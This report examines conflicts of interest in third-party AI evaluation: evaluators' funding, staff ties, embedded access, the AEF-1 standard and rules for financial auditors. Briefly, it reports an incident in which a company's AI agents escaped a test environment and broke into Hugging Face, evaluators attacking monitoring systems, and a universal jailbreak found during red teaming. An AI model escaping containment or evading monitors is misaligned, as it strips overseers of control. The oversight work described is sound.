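# Conflicts of interest and replicable methods in third-party AI evaluation

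## Third-party AI evaluators and their ties to the companies they evaluate

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices. AI companies here are developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. An evaluator might measure how much a model helps someone trying to build a biological weapon, or test whether it can break into a computer network or whether it takes actions nobody asked for. Since 2026 some evaluators have also worked inside the companies, checking how well staff monitor and contain the models the companies use internally.

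Third-party evaluators' findings are useful to governments, customers and the public only if they believe the evaluator. Many evaluators employ former AI company staff, use the companies' models for free, or take payment from the companies. People disagree about how much these ties matter and what could make up for them.

### The main organisations

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. These come up most often:

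- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.
- Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit whose head of governance chairs the evaluators' industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum.
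- Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.
- Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models both before and after their release.

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the centre, and it took its present name that December. Early on, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and it later asked people not to call those tests audits. METR did all of this work under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to influence a release. OpenAI also did not give the team the final version of GPT-4 or let it fine-tune the model (train it further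 for particular tasks).

METR's funding has grown a great deal since then. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR announced about $17 million through that initiative, which pools philanthropic money. CNBC (2026) reported that METR's tax filing for 2024 listed total contributions of $13.6 million. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. These figures are not directly comparable, because the filing covers one year's contributions and the commitments are promises of future money, but the increase is clear. METR says that none of its funding has come from AI companies. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it evaluates employ thousands.

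### From testing through an interface to working inside the company

The company usually lets the evaluator use a model through an API, which allows the evaluator's software to send the model questions or tasks and record its responses. UK AISI describes four techniques in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated tests put large sets of questions to the model, and a second model grades the answers against a marking guide written by human experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a longer task, often a "capture the flag" challenge in which it must find an item hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model or get past its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

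UK AISI estimated that automated tests take a few days and that an assessment with full red teaming or an uplift study takes several weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. On that schedule, the slowest and most informative work has to wait until after release or does not happen. UK AISI also thought the science was too immature for an evaluator to certify that a system is safe, however long the tests run.

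Through an API, an evaluator can see how a model behaves when questioned, but little of what the company does with it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that some risks depend on live internal systems, such as the software that monitors the company's own AI agents for harmful actions, and that a company cannot easily or safely hand such systems to an outsider. METR describes an intermediate arrangement in its *Progress Report* (2026). For its first Frontier Risk Report, it tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies gave it nonpublic information, such as how they used those models themselves.

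An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues count METR's March 2026 assessment at Anthropic as the first of this kind. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research then each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to attack its monitoring system. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

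The same two evaluators also spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They had far less access there than an employee would. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or view the relevant infrastructure data directly, and that there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. "Embedded" can therefore describe different degrees of access.

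### Why outsiders need an evaluator

An AI company knows far more about its models than anyone else does, because it has the training data, the unreleased versions, the internal test results and the records of what went wrong. Outsiders have only the finished product and whatever the company publishes, mostly in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model and often gives little detail on how the company or its evaluators reached their results. The company also benefits from reassuring results, which let it release and sell the model, while worrying results may mean delay, expensive repairs or a product that refuses more of its customers' requests.

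Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI tested the model's safeguards. It took six hours of expert red teaming to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but UK AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), called this a private company "grading its own homework". The safeguards may well have been sound, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

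An outside evaluation adds to a company's own claims only if outsiders have more reason to believe the evaluator than the company. UK AISI said the legitimacy of outside testing comes from independence and the absence of conflicts of interest, including the freedom to choose which risks to test for. As a government institute, it can meet that standard more easily than most evaluators. It is harder for a small nonprofit that needs the company's permission to access the model, or for a consulting firm with other contracts to protect.

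### Ties, conflicts of interest and independence

A tie is any financial, professional, personal or operational link between an evaluator and an AI company. Ties are common in this field. For example, Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists several engagements with OpenAI, including the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Companies, including OpenAI, report their models' scores on it. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research defends charging fees because it wants evaluation to grow into an industry like other established ones, in which evaluators are paid fairly. It does not accept fees that depend on the outcome.

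| Kind of tie | Example |
|---|---|
| Fees | Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. |
| Other commercial business | Accenture, whose Faculty staff evaluate Anthropic's models, also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, as NPR reported. |
| Shares | A tester owns stock in the company under test. Apollo Research takes anyone with such an interest off the evaluation. |
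| Donors with stakes | A donor's wealth depends on an AI company's success. METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. |
| Free model access and computing | AI companies give METR "significant free tokens", that is, free use of their models. |
| Past employment | A tester used to work for the company. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. |
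| Prospective employment | A tester hopes for a job at the company. Charnock and colleagues mention cooling-off periods between such jobs, though as a way to protect trade secrets. |
| Personal relations | METR disclosed that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, according to NPR. |

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to reach one finding rather than another. Not every tie is a conflict. A researcher who left an AI company years ago, kept no shares and has no friends there may have no reason to favour anyone. A conflict can also work against the company being evaluated, since a tester who owns shares in a rival has a reason to find fault. An evaluator with a conflict can still report honestly. METR has acknowledged that its access to nonpublic models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms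 with AI companies. This is a conflict of interest by METR's own account, but it is not evidence that METR has ever softened a finding.

Arguments about evaluators often conflate three qualities that do not always occur together. An evaluator is independent in fact if its ties do not influence its judgement. It is independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect such influence. It is neutral if it has no prior leaning towards a finding, whether from money, loyalty or conviction.

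Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each test the same model's ability to hack. Ana's husband is an engineer at the company that developed it, and she has believed for years that such models are dangerous. Her marriage does not affect her report, so she is independent in fact, but outsiders have reason to doubt it, and she did not start out neutral. Ben is secretly negotiating for a job at the company and softens his report to get it. No outsider could know this, so he is independent in appearance, but he is not independent in fact and did not start out neutral. Cleo starts out neutral, and everyone knows the company is paying her. Halfway through, the company hints that it may not renew her contract, and she leaves a bad result out of her report. She is independent neither in fact nor in appearance.

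Readers of an evaluation cannot observe the evaluator's judgement, but they can examine its ties if they know of them, so the public argument is mostly about ties. But banning every tie would not change Ana's conviction, and a disclosure rule does nothing about Ben unless somebody enforces it.

### The commitments of September 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, only a small circle of professionals discussed these questions. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. His three proposed steps were embedded evaluators at every frontier AI company, coordination within democratic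 countries, and coordination worldwide. Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed would have "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training that produces them. He named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. He called embedding evaluators the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development. Much would therefore depend on the evaluators, because a company that slows down because of a rival's promise is relying on their reports that the rival is keeping it.

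Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed the same day. He wrote that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a great idea and that "we will do the same", as quoted in The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*. Within days Anthropic announced that it would bring in staff from Faculty at its own expense. According to CNBC, Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

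On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary pledges. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding". CNBC noted that the autumn's pledges did not settle who should fund the evaluators, how much access they should have or whom they should report to. Legal duties of this kind are rare. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

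The companies have partly begun to act on their promises. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had chosen the four well, but on weaker terms than Altman had pledged, because OpenAI decides what access to give for each evaluation and shares only some of the resources its own researchers use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had also started working with embedded evaluators, and proposed legislation that would cover them.

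### Four views of what makes an evaluator credible

People in this debate disagree about what should make them trust an outside evaluator, though hardly any of them object to outside evaluation itself. On the strictest view, an evaluator must have no ties to AI companies, which rules out any organisation whose staff or donors have close links to them. Others reply that almost no experts are free of ties, so an evaluator should disclose its ties and follow rules that limit them, such as recusal and cooling-off periods. Those most worried about who chooses and pays the evaluator say it must be somebody other than the company, perhaps a government or a pooled fund. Some focus on methods instead, arguing that it matters much less who first ran an evaluation if other people can repeat it and get the same result.

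## The view that personal and donor ties disqualify an evaluator

On the strictest view, an organisation should not evaluate AI companies if its staff used to work for them or its donors have invested in them. Critics have applied this view mostly to METR, because Amodei proposed the organisation by name in his September essay. That month, the New York Post, commentators on X and news sites abroad looked into METR's staff and funders.

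### Shared staff and shared donors

The computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman makes the broadest case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He was responding to an open letter on the conditions for embedded evaluation from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. One condition was that companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", and Bak-Coleman doubts that many of the Forum's own members are.

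He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and that staff move between all of them. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the risks of AI. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member. Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and has directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder in that movement. METR also lists Longview's pooled funds among its donors.

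Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. This tie connects two evaluators, so it is no reason to think that either would favour an AI company. But when METR and Transluce agree, their shared people and donors give readers less reason to treat the findings as independent.

Bak-Coleman takes his standard from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. METR asks its staff to list every potential conflict of the people working on a risk assessment, and then to consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR wrote this test for individuals on a single piece of work, but Bak-Coleman applies it to the whole field, including its donors, and thinks the field fails.

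He expects to hear that the former employees have sold their shares and that the billionaires have given their stakes to charity. He replies that his concern is the structure and whether the public can see it as legitimate, whatever any individual intends. In this report's terms, he is asking for independence in appearance. He does not claim to have caught METR's staff judging any case dishonestly, and proof that they had judged every case honestly would not satisfy him.

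He also asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell, where an oil-funded charity pays the evaluators. He then cites a foundation that Philip Morris funded and research that drug makers sponsor. In both of these cases the company paid, whereas METR's donors are at most investors in the AI companies, which is a weaker tie. The oil comparison is closer, but it is a thought experiment. It explains why an outsider would be suspicious, but it is not evidence of how often evaluators with such donors get things wrong.

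### METR's replies to the charges

Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reports that METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that its team includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR began at the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI employee. METR does not dispute these facts about its staff. It says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports on companies.

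The accusation that Anthropic pays METR went well beyond the evidence. The Substack author Kevin Bass (2026), whose long post on X drew millions of views, wrote that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* also cites the statement in METR's conflict policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. Bass's post describes no payment from Anthropic to METR, and his case is about METR's donors. METR's free use of the companies' models raises a separate problem.

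Donations from company staff are a better example of the critics' point, because METR's present ban on them replaced a looser rule. In an undated fundraising appeal in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, elizabethbarnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. METR's funding page does not show whether METR received any donations under the old rule. The ban, as worded there, also covers donations made at an employee's direction, but it does not mention former employees who kept their shares.

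METR responds to the suspicion that donors steer its work by saying that independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising. Gifts through its donation platform are unrestricted, so donors cannot earmark them for a project. However, some of its larger funding was for a specific subject. The Audacious Project's money for METR was part of about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. A donor who funds such tests does not influence the results but does help decide what METR looks for.

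The hardest charge to answer concerns donors who own shares in AI companies. Bass bases it on the holdings of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos, citing Forbes, reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later put it at up to 0.8 per cent of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8 per cent comes to about $7.7 billion. Bass says that Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares and provides most of the money for the organisations around METR. He concludes that METR cannot risk publishing anything that would hurt Anthropic.

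Protos did not verify any of this, and an important link is missing because METR's list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that works with it. The list ends with "many others", so either could still be a donor. The latest tax filing for Good Ventures Foundation reports $10.1 billion in assets but does not name Anthropic among them. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring no personal benefit. That answers the suggestion that he is enriching himself, but a foundation that holds Anthropic shares will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and the people who hope for its grants know that.

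METR's donor list has a stronger example than the one Bass chose. It includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, and donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. They may have sold their stakes since, and METR publishes its donors' names without amounts, so an outsider cannot work out what share of its budget comes from people who gain when Anthropic does.

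This would be easy to fix. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more, including about $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so readers can see that Epoch AI depends heavily on one grantmaker. METR states in its policy that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It may well succeed, since its donors include the UK AI Security Institute and foundations with no obvious interest in AI, but readers can't check how broad its funding is.

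### Favour to a company and a leaning towards alarm

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, joined the criticism in September. El Destape, an Argentine news site, reports that he questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. A year earlier, he had accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The accusation is that Anthropic frightens the public so that governments will adopt rules that suit it and that its competitors find hard to meet. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere, and that the accusation was convenient for some of Anthropic's rivals.

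Sacks and Bass treat two suspicions about METR as one. The first is that METR favours Anthropic because of former colleagues and donors who hold shares. The second is that METR's staff and donors are convinced that AI is very dangerous and find danger wherever they look. The first bias would lead METR to miss or play down weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards, while the second would lead it to exaggerate them. A single report cannot do both in its overall judgement of the same safeguards.

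Bass joins the two by arguing that alarm is good for business, because stories of powerful and dangerous AI attract investors to the company that makes it. That argument can work when the question is how capable a model is, since a flatterer and an alarmist would both be tempted to overstate the answer. It does not work when the question is whether Anthropic can control its models, because no customer or investor is reassured to read that it cannot.

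METR's record gives some evidence on each suspicion:

- The vulnerabilities that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026 are awkward for the idea that METR protects the company.
- METR later reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the outcome as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. An evaluator bent on alarm would hardly have agreed about the risk, and one that was protecting Anthropic had little reason to criticise the method.
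- In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, yet believed that they had been about 20 per cent faster. METR's *Why donate?* still lists the finding that such programmers overestimate the benefit of AI. It suited neither the companies selling the tools nor anyone who wanted to show that AI was advancing dangerously fast.
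- In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Fast progress is attractive to investors and also frightening to people who worry about AI, so either bias would have favoured this result.

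Bass's combined theory is hardest to refute for findings like the November report. In a statement reported by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that many of those conclusions matched his own. He added that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. The company's agreement proves little either way when it has reasons to like the conclusions. METR reported internal disagreement and uncertainty about its estimates.

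Four results are too few to clear METR of bias, and someone who picked four others might get a different impression. But these four make it hard to believe that METR always shields Anthropic or always raises the alarm. A better test would be to have evaluators with different donors and convictions examine the same model and see whether METR's results differ from theirs in a consistent direction.

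The two biases also need different remedies. Somebody who fears favouritism can ask METR to turn away donors with shares and keep former Anthropic employees off Anthropic's evaluations. These measures would do little about a leaning towards alarm. METR states on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and that its mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes. People who share that belief are more likely to apply for its jobs and give it money, even if they have no ties to Anthropic. An organisation with no company ties might be more alarmed than METR. To reduce that leaning, METR would have to hire some people who think the danger is overblown, or ask such people to review its drafts.

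### Whether a former job disqualifies

A former job at an AI company can affect an evaluator in several ways, some much more worrying than others. Suppose Dana left OpenAI three years ago and now tests its models. Even if she has no shares or friends there and does not want to go back, her years at the company may affect what she considers normal practice, or she may bear a grudge. An outsider should also ask what she signed when she left, because until 2024 OpenAI had departing staff agree not to disparage the company. Such an agreement could keep her from criticizing OpenAI long after she had stopped feeling any loyalty to it.

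If Dana kept her shares, a finding that lowers OpenAI's value makes her poorer. The effect may be small for one routine test, but it could be large for a report that delays an important model or comes out just before a share sale. This is the easiest of these conflicts to identify and end. She can sell the shares, if the company lets her, or somebody else can do the test.

Loyalty to former colleagues is harder to deal with. It would probably show in small decisions, such as whether Dana accepts an engineer's explanation or asks to see the logs, and whether she calls a flaw "serious" or "notable". She might not notice it. Knowing the engineers also helps, because she can tell which of them would know about a problem and may get a franker answer.

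A ban on former employees of AI companies would not stop evaluators from being influenced by the hope of a future job there. A new graduate who has never worked at OpenAI may want to, and AI companies pay very well. Cooling-off periods exist because of this incentive, and the best-known research on revolving doors has measured it.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) supports the critics. It examines credit analysts, who grade how likely a firm is to repay its debts and who sometimes leave a rating agency to work for a firm they have rated. Because it is difficult to know what rating a firm deserved, the study compared the analyst's rating with another agency's rating of the same firm and tracked how the gap changed before the analyst left. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms, so general leniency does not explain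 the result. Market measures of the firms' credit quality also showed that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

The other study, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) by DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, found nearly the opposite. It followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how tough each lawyer had been by the damages collected relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the case named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined private firms that defend clients against the Commission had been tougher, on the whole, than their colleagues. The paper's explanation is that a hard-fought case shows a lawyer's skill to future employers. It did find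 some signs of leniency among lawyers in the Commission's Washington office.

The most likely reason for the difference is who was hiring. The analyst later went to work for a borrower that gained directly from a generous rating. The law firms were not the defendants, and they could sell the skills of a lawyer who had won difficult cases. An AI evaluator who hopes to join the company under test is in a similar position to the analyst, because the company gains from a favorable report. But the company may also want to hire whoever is best at breaking its safeguards, and finding a serious flaw demonstrates that skill. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether the company fixes the flaw quietly or has to explain it in public.

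Both studies looked at where people went next, so neither shows that a past job makes anyone lenient. Even the analysts' inflated ratings may have been partly sincere, since someone who comes to think highly of a firm may rate it generously and then want to work there. Still, the ratings misled investors whatever the reason. For AI evaluation, the two studies support a rule about testers' next jobs better than a ban based on their previous ones.

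### Whether enough evaluators would remain

The usual reply to the strict view is that it would leave too few people who can do the work. Barnes made this case in her appeal, writing that the safety arguments AI companies present to METR are becoming more complex and increasingly depend on details of how the companies train their models and develop their safeguards. METR therefore needs people who might otherwise work at those companies, and has to compete with the companies' rapidly rising pay.

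This is convincing for some of the work. Someone who has never trained a large model may not know what to ask when an engineer attributes a worrying result to a fault in the training environment. That inexperience would matter most for an embedded evaluator, who has to judge such explanations on the spot. A ban on everyone with company experience could then produce reports from evaluators who have no conflicts of interest but miss the problem. It would also make evaluators depend more on the company's own staff to interpret what they saw.

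It is much less convincing for the rest. A test of whether a model can break into a network needs a good security specialist, many of whom have never worked for an AI company. A study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory needs biologists and people who know how to run experiments. Charnock and colleagues recommend involving several evaluation organisations when one team lacks some of the expertise. In such a collaboration, people with company experience could explain how the systems work, and colleagues without it could decide what to conclude.

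Barnes's appeal contains no estimate of how many competent people a ban would exclude, and METR has an obvious interest in the answer. The number could also change if universities and governments had more access to advanced models, because they could then train evaluators who wouldn't need a company job to learn the work. That would take years, and the companies want evaluators inside their offices now.

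The evaluators' defenders sometimes overstate what a shortage of experts would justify. A real shortage would be a reason to let former OpenAI employees work as evaluators, and perhaps to let some of them evaluate OpenAI. But it would not justify letting them keep OpenAI shares while they do this work, because selling the shares would not make them any less expert. Nor would it excuse an evaluator from publishing how much each donor gave.

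## The view that ties can be disclosed and limited by rules

People who hold this view accept that most competent evaluators will have some tie to an AI company, and they want rules that keep the tie from affecting the evaluation. A rule can ban a tie outright, for example by making an evaluator sell its shares. It can also allow the tie but remove the person who has it from the work, or require the evaluator to disclose it so that readers can judge for themselves. NPR reported in September 2026 that evaluators had no uniform set of rules. The rules they have written for themselves rely heavily on disclosure.

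### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The main attempt at common rules is AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025 and describes it as a standard and checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded. Evaluators answer the checklist's questions for each evaluation. Transluce, METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were early adopters.

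Its main clauses on ties cover control, ownership, employment and disclosure:

- **Control (section 2.2).** The company under test, which the standard calls the system provider, must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- **Ownership (section 2.4(3)).** The evaluator has to disclose a competitor's equity stake in it. A rival of the company under test could therefore own part of the evaluator, as long as readers know.
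- **Employment (section 2.4(5)).** The evaluator has to state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or one of its direct competitors.
- **Disclosure (section 2.4).** The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".

Section 2.2 is the strictest of these because an evaluator that the company controls cannot meet the standard. Section 2.4 requires disclosure, so an evaluator with a serious conflict can comply by describing it and then continue the work.

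This makes AEF-1 easy to follow. A nonprofit with a small staff can fill in a checklist, but it might not be able to replace a tester whose shares create a conflict of interest. But the evaluator decides which potential conflicts are "relevant", and it has an obvious reason to leave out an embarrassing one.

### The conditions for embedded evaluators

Ties matter more when evaluators are embedded, because an evaluator with an office at the company sees more and spends more time with the people whose work it judges. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published six days after Amodei's September essay, set out further terms. More than 100 people initially signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories run or work for evaluators, so people whom the conditions would bind helped write them.

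The letter is stricter than AEF-1 about ownership. It says that no frontier AI company, including rivals of the company under test, should own or govern an embedded evaluator. Evaluators also should not have other significant commercial business with these companies, a condition Accenture would find hard to meet. They should "disclose and mitigate" their conflicts, so telling readers that a tester owns shares is not enough.

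The letter rules out any reward that depends on the findings. If a company paid $200,000 for a favourable report and nothing for a critical one, nobody would trust the favourable report. An honest evaluator loses nothing under this condition, but an evaluator on a fixed fee can still hope for another contract.

The Forum also wants evaluators to keep full editorial control. Companies could still redact material to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, but only through a time-limited process. The Forum wants companies to limit nondisclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to the board. The signatories also ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even if the evaluator reaches an unflattering conclusion.

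Two other conditions deal with problems that disclosure can't solve. Companies should embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree, which would make it easier to notice if one were consistently lenient. Companies should also give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, because even an evaluator with no conflicts can miss a problem if the company withholds relevant records.

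Anthropic's arrangements only partly meet the condition on editorial control. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is developing three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, in the third tier, has access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to those in the second tier. Anthropic cannot veto its findings. SecureBio was still in the first tier while reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

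First-tier evaluators do not have meaningful editorial control. Anthropic may have good reason to check a biosecurity report before publication, because the details could help someone make a weapon. But its terms with METR show that it could do this without the power to block the whole report.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi quotes a further term that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule would stop Apollo from publishing one employee's mistaken remark as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether the public learns of a problem when an employee's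 account is the only evidence.

### The rules for financial auditors

Accountants have dealt with similar problems for much longer. A company that sells shares to the American public must hire and pay an outside auditor to check its accounts. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron collapsed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets the main rules on auditors' independence, and the PCAOB adds its own rules and inspects audit firms.

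The SEC's general test, in Rule 2-01 of its Regulation S-X, is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. METR's conflict-of-interest policy applies a similar test, and both are about independence in appearance. The SEC does not leave everything to this general test, however. It and the PCAOB also have specific rules:

- People on the audit team may not own any of the client's shares directly, however few, and nor may their spouses or dependants.
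- An auditor may not keep the client's books, value its assets or design its financial information systems. It would otherwise end up checking its own work.
- The fee may not depend on the result of the audit.
- A former employee of the client who joins the audit firm may not take part in the audit of any period in which they worked for the client.
- If a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting, the audit firm generally has to wait a year before it can audit that client as an independent firm.
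- The partner who leads the audit has to step aside after five years and stay away for another five.
- A team member who discusses a job with the client has to report it at once. The firm must then take that person off the audit and consider reviewing the work they have already done.

Auditors disclose their ties too, but mainly to the client's audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the audit. Every year the firm must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence and discuss the possible effects with the committee. The committee can ask questions and recommend or arrange a change of auditor, while someone who reads an AI evaluation online has no such powers over the evaluator.

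The history of these rules suggests that auditors need someone to check on them. In 2000, an investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers found more than 8,000 violations of the independence rules, many of them involving investments in clients. These violations, some due to carelessness, occurred even though the firm already had rules and asked its partners to report their holdings.

The general test has also proved useful in cases the specific rules didn't cover. In 2016 Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle SEC charges that two audit partners had become too close to people at their clients. One had a close friendship with a client's chief financial officer, and the other had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. It would be hard to write a rule that defines friendship by the number of dinners shared, but a regulator who can see the expense claims can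 recognise an extreme case.

AI evaluators have no regulator of this kind. The Forum can publish a standard and its members can promise to follow it, but nobody inspects their shareholdings or interviews their staff. AI evaluation also has far fewer experts than accountancy. A large audit firm can usually replace a partner it removes from an audit, while METR may have only one or two people who understand a particular system.

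### One evaluator under both sets of rules

Suppose Emil left an AI company eight months ago and now works for a small evaluator. He still owns $300,000 worth of the company's shares. The evaluator uses the company's models and computing for free, and Emil relies on both for his tests. The company has also offered him a job, and he has not yet answered. The evaluator asks him to lead an evaluation of the company's newest model.

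Under AEF-1, Emil can truthfully answer that he does not work for the company while he evaluates it. His shares, free computing and job offer are all potential conflicts of interest, so a sensible reading of section 2.4 would have the evaluator disclose them. It should probably disclose his recent employment too. After these disclosures, the section does not stop Emil from leading the evaluation.

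If Emil were a financial auditor, he would have to sell his shares before joining the team. The job offer would take him off the audit at least until he refused it. He could not help audit any period in which he had worked for the company, which would probably rule out the current year's accounts.

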